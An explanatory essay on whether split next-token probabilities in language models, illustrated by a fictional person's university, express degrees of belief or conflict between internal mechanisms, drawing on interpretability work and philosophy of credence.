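# Split output probabilities in language models: degrees of belief or conflict between mechanisms

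## How a language model comes to divide probability between answers

A language model is a computer system that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and predicting again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. When a model answers a factual question, it often assigns probability to more than one answer. If those answers cannot all be right, its output probability is split between them.

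When a language model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, the split may reflect an uncertain opinion that favors the first. It may also result from two competing processes inside the network, each of which would have given its own answer almost all the probability if the other were absent. Because both situations can produce exactly the same numbers, it is hard to tell what a model believes, if it believes anything, and whether it describes its own confidence truthfully.

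The running example is a fictional person, Tessa Marlow, who attended one university. Given the prompt "Tessa Marlow studied at the University of", the model assigns 60% probability to "Alder", 40% to "Birch", and a negligible amount to everything else. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created a similar situation in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They trained language models on short biographies of 2,000 fictional people, and for 1,000 of them they added a second biography that differed from the first in only one fact, either the university or the employer. They used random words as university names so that the models' earlier training could not interfere.

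### From the prompt to a score for each word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are roughly words, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, has an example of a 12-word German title split into 27 tokens. In the Marlow example, "Alder" and "Birch" are one token each, which keeps the sums short. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers.

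*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear description of what a layer does in a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Each position in the text has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Every layer reads the sum, computes something from it, and adds the result back in, while the stream itself does no computing.

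Much of the writing comes from attention heads. A head gives each earlier position in the text a weight, gathers information from the heavily weighted ones, and adds the resulting vector to the sum at the current position. For the Marlow prompt, the prediction comes from the last position, the word "of". That word carries no information about Marlow by itself, so attention heads have to bring in whatever the earlier positions hold about her. Other components, called feed-forward blocks, then process that information.

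The heads in one layer run in parallel, and none can use another's output until the next layer. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model and one of the models Pham and colleagues tested, has 1,200 heads across all its layers. One head might add a vector that favours "Alder" while another in the same layer adds one that favours "Birch", and both vectors go into the total. A later layer can react to this, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase earlier contributions by adding their negative. The design therefore allows a later component to settle a disagreement but does not guarantee that any will.

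After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum that includes a term from every attention head and every feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum in full.

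### From scores to one written word

Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so the model still has to turn them into probabilities. It does so with a function called softmax:

probability of a token = e^(its logit / T) ÷ (the sum of e^(logit / T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the developer chooses. Suppose T is 1 and the logits are 12.405 for "Alder" and 12.000 for "Birch", with everything else far below. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum at the bottom of the formula and leaves e^(12.405 − 12.000) = e^0.405, which is about 1.5. Alder is therefore one and a half times as probable as Birch, which gives 60% and 40%. Logits of 3.405 and 3.000 would give the same split if everything else were still far below. The ratio would also be the same if other words took 5% of the probability, leaving 57% for Alder and 38% for Birch. At T =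 1, the ratio depends only on the logit difference, 0.405, which is the logarithm of 60/40 and so is called the log-odds.

Researchers who study models' internals often work with this difference for the same reason. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) tracks how each earlier word widens or narrows the gap between two logits to explain why a small GPT-2 model continues a sentence with "has" where "have" would be a grammatical error.

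Temperature changes the split without changing anything inside the network. It divides the gap between the two answers' logits before softmax turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap doubles to 0.811, the ratio of the probabilities becomes 1.5 squared, or 2.25, and the split moves to about 69% and 31%.

| Temperature | Logit difference after dividing by T | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
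| 2 | 0.203 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.405 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.811 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 4.055 | 98% | 2% |

A user can change the output probabilities by changing the temperature, which makes it difficult to read them as degrees of confidence. Keeling and Street (2024) raise this problem in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* and offer a way around it. The temperature that developers use in training, typically 1, is a better choice for measuring confidence than other temperatures, because the network learned its probabilities at that setting. All percentages for the Marlow example are at temperature 1 unless otherwise stated.

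In the last step, the computer picks a token at random, weighted by probability, so that in 100 separate runs of the prompt about 60 produce "Alder" and 40 produce "Birch". Many systems trim the list of candidates first. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p. If p is 0.5, "Alder" exceeds the threshold on its own, so all 100 runs produce "Alder". A user who saw only those answers would think the model was certain, even though the output distribution (the full set of next-token probabilities) was still 60/40.

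The model appends the chosen token to the text, then predicts the next one. Once "Alder" has been added, it is part of the input for every later prediction, and the words that follow tend to fit it. The visible text does not show the 40%.

Answers often take more than one token, and a model can divide its probability between tokens without dividing it between competing answers. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model may divide its first-token probability between "Charles" and "The", as Jurafsky and Martin note, but both can begin a correct answer. A chat model may well begin with "Certainly" or "Sure", which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions as one reason why first-token probabilities match accuracy poorly. The relevant split then comes later, where the sentence has to name a university. The probability of an answer several tokens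 long is the product of the probabilities at each step.

### Base models and post-trained models

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the right token more probable. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early GPT model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions with good responses, then usually on pairs of responses in which one is better, and lately also on problems whose answers a computer can check.

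These stages push the probabilities toward different targets. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains the difference with a biased coin. A system meant to match what people write about coin tosses should reproduce the proportions in the text, while a system meant to be right as often as possible should answer "heads" every time if heads is even slightly more likely. Pretraining is the first kind of task. If 60% of texts like the Marlow prompt continue with "Alder", an ideal base model gives "Alder" a probability of 60%. Training on rewards is closer to the second, because each reward goes to a single response and a model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the best one. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier distribution, so some probability remains on other answers.

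*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures this effect in OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers have released the whole training pipeline. The models had to produce answers in specified proportions, and their error was scored from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). A model that should mix Alder and Birch 60/40 but always wrote "Alder" would score 0.4. The base model's average score was 0.236. The score rose to 0.321 after training on example responses, 0.411 after training on preferences, and 0.442 after training on checkable problems. Producing a mixture on request differs from answering a factual question, and even the base model did not sample reliably. Still, the steady rise is a reason to check which kind of model produced a given 60%, because a base model's probability is primarily an estimate about text, while a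 post-trained model's probability also reflects training that pushed it toward one preferred response.

Neither is yet a belief about Tessa Marlow. *Are language models rational?* (2024) states that the probabilities in a language model concern the next token, not how strongly the model believes something.

### Two readings of the same 60%

According to the credence reading, a split in the output probabilities reflects how strongly the model believes each answer. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. On this view, the model has a credence of about 0.6 that Marlow studied at Alder and 0.4 that she studied at Birch, and the output probabilities result from these credences.

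On the conflict reading, the model need not have an internal state that represents a degree of belief. Instead, separate mechanisms favour different answers, and nothing resolves the disagreement. A mechanism here is a part of the network, such as a group of heads, whose effect an experimenter can isolate. If one mechanism raises the log-odds of Alder over Birch by 6 and another lowers them by 5.595, the difference of 0.405 gives Alder about 60% and Birch about 40%, although either mechanism alone would put more than 99% on its own answer.

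A split probability may reflect both a degree of belief and a conflict between mechanisms. A jury can divide seven to five with every juror certain, and the division can still be a fair guide to how strong the case was. Similarly, the strength with which each mechanism pushes toward its university might reflect how much evidence the model encountered for that university. Their combined effect might then function as the model's degree of belief, even though no single mechanism represents any uncertainty.

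The choice between these readings first affects what a developer can accurately print next to the answer. "60% confident" is a fair report of the model's state if the credence reading is right, but it describes a state the model does not have if only the conflict reading is right. The number might be useful either way, because someone deciding whether to rely on "Alder" mostly wants to know how often answers with a 60% probability are correct, whatever produced the figure. However, Keeling and Street observe that researchers who measure model confidence commonly also want models to report their internal states honestly. Percentages that match how often a model is correct don't establish this, since the model could produce them merely by imitating a person who is good at estimating.

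The distinction also matters for the plain sentence "Tessa Marlow studied at the University of Alder". If the model has a credence of 0.6 in Alder, asserting this without qualification overstates its confidence, as it would for a person who was only leaning toward Alder. If the split comes purely from conflict between mechanisms, the fault is harder to identify. The model then has no doubt to conceal, so "I think it was Alder, but I'm not sure" would be inaccurate too. Yet the flat assertion suggests a settled view, and in four runs out of ten the same model, with the same weights and prompt, would have asserted Birch just as flatly. A truthful report would have to mention that what the model learned points to both Alder and Birch, which describes a disagreement and involves no percentage.

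## What would make an output probability a degree of belief

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person or machine to have a credence in a proposition (a claim that is either true or false). The answer determines what kind of evidence could show that the 60% on "Alder" is a credence.

### Belief measured by choices

One long-standing method uses bets. Someone who considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if Tessa Marlow studied at Alder, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 0.6 that she did. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave this idea its classic form. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey took the resulting number to measure something in the person's mind. Three years later, in "Probability and Partial Belief", he instead treated a person's probabilities as a consistency condition on the theory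 that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Both views still have defenders, and Keeling and Street call them mentalist and behaviourist. To a mentalist, a credence is a real mental state that, together with a person's desires, helps cause what the person does. To a behaviourist, it is a formal construct that an observer derives from the person's choices. The derivation uses a theorem of the American statistician Leonard Savage. If someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms (for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then exactly one set of credences, combined with a scale of values, represents that person as always maximising expected utility. A mentalist can say that a woman bought the Alder ticket because she had a credence of 0.6, but a behaviourist can't cite the credence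 as a cause, because it only summarises purchases like this one.

Bets can also mismeasure degrees of belief. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that a person's degree of belief in a claim can differ from their degree of belief that the claim would be true if they bet on it. Someone may be 90% confident of falling asleep by midnight and still refuse a large bet on it at those odds, because the bet would keep them awake. Problems like this have led some philosophers to stop defining degrees of belief through choices and instead treat the notion as basic, justifying it by its role in a theory of rational belief.

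According to Keeling and Street, researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it in the mentalist sense, as a state inside the model. These researchers ask the model for a percentage, count its answers over repeated runs or read its output probabilities, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. They also hope to learn how the model processes a question, which they could not learn from a construct derived from its choices. If a state counts as a credence because of the role it plays in producing behaviour, a trained network could contain one, just as a brain could. But something in the network has to play that role, and Keeling and Street judged the evidence for this inconclusive in 2024.

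The behaviourist also has a practical problem. Economists can encourage people to report their credences honestly by paying them according to the Brier score. A person who announces a probability x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her credence in Alder is 0.6, she can expect 76 cents from announcing 0.6, 75 cents from announcing either 0.5 or 0.7, and 60 cents from announcing 1. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that this method does not carry over to language models, because a model cannot collect the money and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could.

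Researchers can still look for credences in behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find it useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and the predictions generally work better for more capable models.

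The conflict reading could still be correct despite such a result. Suppose the model contains two committed mechanisms, meaning that each would put nearly all the probability on its own university if the other were removed. If their relative strength stays the same across prompts, the model will behave as regularly as something with a credence of 0.6. A behaviourist would have no reason not to call this a credence, but a mentalist would want to know whether anything inside the network encodes the 0.6 and affects what the model does.

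### Three bridges from words to propositions

Output probabilities belong to tokens, and credences belong to propositions. "Alder" on its own is not a claim and cannot be true or false. Anyone who reads the 60% as a credence therefore needs a rule for getting from one to the other. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and examine three, all of which start from a yes/no question. For the running example, the question is "Did Tessa Marlow study at the University of Alder?" Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the first word of its response:

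| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 44% |
| Other words for yes, such as "Sure" or "Absolutely" | 4% |
| "No" | 26% |
| Other words for no, such as "Nope" | 6% |
| "Probably", "Perhaps", "Unsure" and the like | 15% |
| Anything else | 5% |

The simple bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes":

credence in Alder = P("Yes") = 0.44

Synonyms defeat it. A model that answers "Absolutely" has affirmed the claim just as much as one that answers "Yes", and nothing justifies counting one word and ignoring the other. The additive principle repairs this by including every word that means yes:

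credence in Alder = P("Yes") + P(synonyms of "Yes") = 0.44 + 0.04 = 0.48

Stray tokens cause a problem for the additive principle. A model gives some probability to words that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as Keeling and Street's examples "triangle" and "Basingstoke", so the probabilities of the yes words and the no words add up to less than 1. In the table they add up to 0.80. The additive principle puts the credence in Alder below one half, even though the model is 1.5 times as likely to affirm the claim as to deny it.

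The normalised principle drops the stray tokens and rescales the rest:

credence in Alder = P(yes words) ÷ (P(yes words) + P(no words)) = 0.48 ÷ 0.80 = 0.60

This agrees with the original split, and the reasoning is sensible, since affirming and denying are attitudes to a claim and "triangle" expresses no attitude. But "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" do express attitudes, and the formula discards them along with "triangle". Keeling and Street conclude that the principle fails. They also doubt that a more complicated principle would help, because it would have to combine the probability that the model gives to a word with the degree of confidence that the word expresses. There is no obvious way to combine a 44% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "Probably".

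Leaving out hedged answers hardly changes the result in the table. If "Probably" has 12% and counts as a full yes, the result rises to 0.65. If it counts as seven-tenths of a yes, the result is 0.61. The omission matters a great deal when most answers are hedged. For example, a model might answer "Probably" 98% of the time, "Yes" 1.9% and "No" 0.1%. Under the normalised principle, only the "Yes" and "No" answers count, so the model's credence is 0.95, which is more confidence than most people mean by "probably".

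Keeling and Street's last objection applies to all three principles. "Did Tessa Marlow study at the University of Alder?" and "Is it true that Tessa Marlow studied at the University of Alder?" mean the same thing, but models can give different probabilities after each. If the first wording yields 0.60 and the second 0.71, it is arbitrary to base a bridge principle on one rather than the other.

Yes/no questions can also test whether a model's probabilities for competing answers are consistent. When the model completes "Tessa Marlow studied at the University of", softmax makes its probabilities add up to 1, so 60% on "Alder" leaves at most 40% for "Birch" whatever happens inside the network. Softmax doesn't impose this limit across separate questions about the two universities. The model might give "yes" a probability of 0.60 for Alder and 0.55 for Birch, which would be incoherent for anyone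 who knows that she attended only one. The fact that the original probabilities add up to 1 is therefore no evidence that the model's beliefs, if it has any, are consistent.

### A defence of the ratio

Hofweber and colleagues, in *Are language models rational?*, arrive at nearly the same formula as the normalised principle and defend it. They start from the question "Is it the case that p?", where p stands for any proposition. They add up the probabilities of all responses that assent to p, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", do the same for responses that dissent, and define:

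credence in p = P(assent) ÷ (P(assent) + P(dissent))

It would be simpler to make the model answer only "yes" or "no", either by instructing it to or by blocking all other tokens and rescaling the two that remain. Hofweber and colleagues mention this option but prefer a method that applies to every model as it stands. An instruction changes the text that the model is continuing, and blocking tokens changes the model itself. For practical work, they accept an approximation that compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the unaltered output. In the example, this gives 0.44 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.63.

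They exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure" and "I doubt that" on purpose. A speaker should say "I am certain" only when her credence is very high. To test whether a model follows that rule, a researcher needs a measure of its credence that does not already depend on such phrases. Keeling and Street object that the formula then discards relevant evidence. Excluding hedged answers barely changes the number when they are rare, so both sides can be satisfied. But when hedged answers take up most of the probability, the objection seems right, because the ratio then depends on a small part of what the model would write.

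Hofweber and colleagues have a better reply to the problem of rewording. Their definition does not require assent to "not p" to equal dissent from p. Rational believers ought to meet that condition, but someone who fails to meet it still has credences, though irrational ones. By the same reasoning, a model that gives 0.60 after one wording and 0.71 after another would have slightly incoherent credences. People's answers also shift with the wording of a question. But if the model's probability swung between 0.9 and 0.2 with every paraphrase, it would be hard to say which opinion it held, even irrationally.

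The definition covers only what they call revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers, so it would not work for a model that had learned to lie. It also presupposes that the model has beliefs, and here Hofweber and colleagues separate base models from post-trained ones. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. Pretraining adjusts a network to match text, so an internal state that helps with this is not defective even if it misrepresents the world. The state may carry information about the world without being a belief, as animal tracks in the snow do. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for the network's internal states, and so make them beliefs. On this account, an output probability of 60% may be a credence in a post-trained model but not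 in a base model. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the weakness that human raters reward what they take to be true.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject inferences from a system's training goal to what the trained system contains. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, not true beliefs, yet humans track the truth in many areas because it helps them survive and reproduce. Predicting text might likewise lead a network to track the truth. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still insist that a belief must have truth as its proper function. For the Marlow split, the mechanism matters more than the function, because the credence and conflict readings differ over what happens inside the network when it answers, and an experimenter can investigate that without first deciding what the network is for.

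### Continuing a text or giving the right answer

Training for truthfulness creates a difficulty of its own, because a model should distribute its probability differently when the aim is to be right than when the aim is to match text. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, add a third aim, matching the probability of the event in question, and argue that the wording of a prompt can change which aim applies. For example, a model continuing the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" should write "are" about as often as people do. If the prompt instead asks for the most likely next word, and "are" is the most common continuation, the model should answer "are" almost every time.

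The same contrast applies to Marlow. Suppose a model does have a credence of 0.6 in Alder and 0.4 in Birch, and has to give one answer. If it always writes "Alder", its chance of being right is 60%. If it writes "Alder" 60% of the time and "Birch" 40%, its chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. The model does better to put all the probability on "Alder" and express its doubt in words. It could give "I think it was Alder, but I'm not sure" a probability close to 1 and still convey its credence. Wagner and Abend therefore object to studies that treat the probability of producing an answer as the model's confidence and then fault the model when its wording does not match.

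This is a problem for the credence reading, because a model trained to be right would ideally drop the 40% altogether. If a split survives such training, the cause may be incomplete training, the penalty for drifting from the earlier distribution, or mechanisms that still compete. None of these explanations requires a credence of 0.6. However, Wagner and Abend describe ideal models. Their argument shows that an output probability need not equal a credence, but it leaves open whether the two correspond in an actual network.

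The share of texts that say something also need not equal the probability that it is true. Wagner and Abend cite a study by Paik and colleagues in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. The share can also understate how strong the evidence is. If 101 independent sources each had a 60% chance of naming Marlow's university correctly and a 40% chance of naming the wrong one, about 60 would be right, and the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A reader who knew those chances and saw 60% of the sources name Alder should be almost certain of Alder. If the sources naming Alder had all copied one careless source, the same 60% would be much weaker evidence. A base model that matched the texts perfectly would give Alder a probability of 60% in both cases.

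A fair coin separates these quantities more clearly. Suppose a model is given the sentence "The referee tossed a fair coin, and it landed on" and assigns 50% to "heads" and 50% to "tails". It could do this without lacking any information. The 50% describes the coin's chances, and no record could change it, because the sentence does not concern a particular toss whose result could be looked up. Even for a real toss, a person who had not seen the result would have a credence of 0.5 in heads while being certain that the coin was fair. Marlow's university, by contrast, is a settled fact that a better-informed model could state.

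A model asked to guess the toss of a fair coin could say "heads" every time without losing accuracy, because both guesses are equally good. If the question is how likely heads is, the best response is "50%", with an output probability near 1. The same information can therefore produce an even split between "heads" and "tails", no split, or a probability near 1 on the answer "50%". The even split may not appear when it should, since Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models generally lean towards "heads" even when the prompt says that the coin is fair. Of the methods they compare, only asking for an explicit probability aims directly at the likelihood of the event, but it has weaknesses too, such as sensitivity to the order in which a prompt lists the options.

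The coin also raises the question of whether a credence must involve a thought about probability. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz defends the view that credences are thoughts about how probable the evidence makes a claim. Lennertz answers an objection about people who know that their evidence is strong but not which way it points. For example, someone who has Marlow's academic record in a script she cannot read may have a middling credence in Alder. Yet she does not think that the probability of Alder on her evidence is near 50%, because she knows that the record nearly settles the matter. If Lennertz is right, a 60/40 split in how often a network writes each name could not be a credence unless the network also represented something about how well the evidence supports each university.

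### Four standards for a belief inside the network

Since bets and payments do not work on language models, Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look inside them. Researchers can read and change every number in a network, though they cannot read a person's mind. They would look for an internal representation of truth, a way for the network to mark a claim as true, false or likely to some degree and to use that mark in working out what to write. The usual tool is a probe, a separate model that receives some of the network's internal numbers, but not the prompt, and estimates from them whether the network takes the claim to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it does, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. The standards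 concern internal states, but they can also serve as conditions for calling a split in output probabilities a degree of belief.

Accuracy requires that what the probe decodes be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If the model has credences, we can grade them with a rule like the Brier score. The test needs many questions, because a single answer about Marlow could be right or wrong whatever the model's credence was. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard because beliefs are supposed to explain why a model succeeds, and mostly false beliefs would not.

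The accuracy criterion alone is easy to satisfy by accident. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on simple factual sentences without negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

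Coherence requires credences to obey the laws of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. They should also extend to combinations of claims. If the 60% on "Alder" is a credence, the model's credence that Marlow did not study there should be near 40%, and its credence that she studied at Alder or Birch should be near 100%. "The University of Alder counts Tessa Marlow among its former students" should also get about 60%. Researchers can therefore test Keeling and Street's objection about rewording by measuring these probabilities. But coherence is not sufficient either, because a network that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass many of these checks.

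Uniformity means that one method of decoding beliefs should work across subjects. A method that recovered beliefs about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in a network's internal space that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. They regard this standard as partly practical, since better tools may reveal a common pattern that simple probes miss. For splits, uniformity would mean that 60% on a university and 60% on a chemical element come from the same kind of internal state. There is little reason to expect this if each split comes from whichever mechanisms happen to conflict on that question.

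The last standard, use, is the hardest to test. It requires the network to rely on the representation as a believer relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a prompt that asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple outside on a rainy day. Researchers would alter the model's internal numbers so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommended the newspaper, it would probably have been relying on that representation. Without such a test, a successful probe shows little about belief. Keeling and Street note that if a model happened to want true claims to be true, a probe could predict which claims are true from the model's desires rather than its beliefs.

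For Marlow, a test of use could start with a request to engrave her university on a plaque. A model that uses a credence of 0.6 should suggest checking the name first in nearly every run, because a 40% risk of engraving the wrong one is high. If researchers raise the internal 0.6 to 0.99, the model should stop suggesting a check. If the model instead has two mechanisms, each fully committed to its own answer, they would compete again on this request. The model would engrave "Alder" in some runs and "Birch" in others, without suggesting a check in either case. The exception is a network in which a later component registers how evenly the two mechanisms are matched and makes the model more cautious when the balance is close. The balance would then function as a credence, even though each mechanism was fully committed to its own answer.

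## How conflict differs from ignorance and from ambiguity

A model could give "Alder" and "Birch" 50% each because it has no information about Tessa Marlow, because it holds two firm and incompatible records of her, or because it knows of two women with that name. Only the second case is a conflict. Since the output is the same in all three cases, a definition of conflict has to refer to what happens inside the network.

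### Three conditions for a conflict

A split comes from conflict when three conditions hold:

1. An experimenter can switch off the mechanism behind one answer and leave the mechanism behind the other working much as before.
2. Each mechanism is committed, so that on its own it would put nearly all the probability on its own answer.
3. No further process settles between the mechanisms before the model produces its output.

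Softmax and random token sampling do not count as settling the conflict, because neither uses information about what supports each answer. A later layer would count if it responded to the conflict by suppressing "Birch", but not if it only registered how evenly the two mechanisms are matched, as in the plaque example. A split can therefore meet all three conditions and still express a degree of belief.

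### Four routes to 50/50

A records office could tell half the callers who ask where Marlow studied "Alder" and the other half "Birch." In the simplest case, a single clerk is guessing from a single file with a smudged entry. She is unsure, and the office has no separate parts that disagree.

Now suppose that two clerks each have a clean file. One is certain of Alder and the other is certain of Birch. They have not compared their files, and they toss a coin to decide who answers each call. This office meets all three conditions. If either clerk goes home, every caller gets the same answer.

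A committee can also produce an even split when each member has only weak evidence. Suppose five members have evidence for Alder and five for Birch, and each piece shifts the log-odds by 0.2. The shifts sum to zero, which gives 50/50. If one Birch supporter leaves, the split moves only to 55/45, and if all five leave, Alder still gets only 73%. No member is committed to either option, and 50% is a fair summary of what the committee knows.

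The committee example shows a weakness in the definition. If the committee had fifty members instead of ten, removing all twenty-five Birch supporters would give Alder a probability above 99%. Together they would look like a committed mechanism, although none of them has more than a mild opinion. Sorting the terms of any nearly balanced sum into positive and negative groups would make it look like a conflict in the same way. The experimenter therefore has to identify the mechanisms by something other than the direction in which they push on this question. For example, a group of heads might count as one mechanism because it also retrieves Marlow's employer from the same biography.

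In the last office, a clerk has complete records of two women called Tessa Marlow, one from Alder and one from Birch, and the caller has not said which one she means. The philosopher David Lewis discusses this kind of ambiguity in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Strictly speaking, an ambiguous sentence is neither true nor false, but each of its readings is one or the other. "Tessa Marlow studied at Alder" is true of one woman and false of the other, so the two answers do not contradict each other. Inside a network, the two lookups could still resemble a conflict, because each might be separable and committed.

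Adding a detail to the question distinguishes ambiguity from conflict. If there are two Marlows born in different years, giving a year of birth would put all the probability on one university. It would not settle the disagreement between the two certain clerks, because their files describe the same woman. The paired biographies that Pham and colleagues wrote are cases of conflict, since no other detail could favour either version.

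| Office | Separable parts? | Each part committed? | Does anything settle it? | What would end the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk in doubt | No | No | Nothing to settle | A legible copy of the file |
| Two certain clerks and a coin | Yes | Yes | No | The absence of either clerk |
| A committee adding up evidence | Yes | No | The chair weighs the evidence, which comes out even | More evidence |
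| Two people of the same name | Possibly | Yes, about different people | Nothing to settle | Asking which Marlow |

### Why the percentages look the same

Suppose a model's output is the plain average of two mechanisms. One gives Alder a probability of 0.5 + d and the other gives it 0.5 − d, where d is any number from 0 to 0.5. Then:

probability of Alder = ½(0.5 + d) + ½(0.5 − d) = 0.5

The d cancels, so the output is the same whether each mechanism gives Alder 50% (d = 0) or one gives it 99% and the other 1% (d = 0.49). A researcher therefore cannot recover d from any quantity calculated from the output alone, such as its entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is). Asking the same question a thousand times does not help, because the answers are draws from the same distribution. The same problem arises in a network that adds logits, since +6 and −6 cancel as exactly as +0.1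 and −0.1.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) makes the same point about groups of models. Five versions of a model that each give most of their probability to a different answer can have the same average probabilities as five that all spread their probability across those answers in the same way.

### Beliefs in separate fragments

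Lewis once held inconsistent beliefs about Princeton. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Lewis denied that he had ever believed the conjunction of the three. His beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and he used different fragments in different situations. One contained the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran northeast–southwest.

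Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, suggests representing such a person with a set of credence functions, one for each fragment, and specifying when each guides behaviour. Lewis's credence that Nassau Street ran east–west would be high when he was on the street and low when he was on the train. A single credence of 0.5 would wrongly predict that he would hesitate in both places.

Conflict over Marlow goes further than this, because both mechanisms act on the same prompt and affect the same word, whereas Lewis's fragments took turns. Egan allows fragments to act at the same time, and borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's example of a shrewd chess player who wins his own game while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice. But in that example, one fragment controls his moves and the other controls his advice. The idea of fragments could be tested by giving the model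 a prompt in the style of one biography. If its two records of Marlow are fragments in Lewis's sense, the prompt might activate only the record from that biography, and the 60/40 split would then disappear.

Egan also separates ignorance from a failure to use what one knows. Lucille cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she replies "Yes, of course." A model could likewise divide its probability evenly when completing a sentence about Marlow, yet confidently answer a yes/no question about Alder. An even split on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of ignorance. But a theorist who can add a fragment for every odd response can fit any behaviour, and Egan accepts that fragments need some limit to explain anything. Sorting committee members by their votes has the same problem.

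### A set of credences instead of one

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed another alternative to representing a degree of belief with a single number in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974). On his view, a rational person can regard several probability functions as permissible without having settled on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee, with each function representing one member's opinion.

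Levi (2000), in *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities*, insists on the difference between two things a set of probabilities can represent. Someone may have one exact credence but be able to describe it only vaguely. Or the credence itself may be indeterminate, so that even perfect self-knowledge would not reveal a number. Levi thought that an indeterminate credence could come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not justify a number.

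A small improvement to a bet shows how a set of permissible credences differs from a single credence of 0.5. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if Marlow studied at Alder and another pays $1 if she studied at Birch. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each values both tickets at 50 cents. If the Alder ticket's prize rises to $1.01, she values it at 50.5 cents and prefers it. Suppose instead that her permissible credences in Alder run from 0.1 to 0.9. The improved Alder ticket is then worth about 10 cents to the Birch ticket's 90 at one end of the range, and about 91 cents to the Birch ticket's 10 at the other. The extra cent doesn't determine which ticket she should prefer, because the Alder ticket is still worth more on some of her permissible credences and less on others. On Levi's theory she may choose either, since each is best according to at least one permissible function. In *Hard Choices* (1986),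 he applied the same approach to conflicts between values, where people often have to act without having balanced one value against another.

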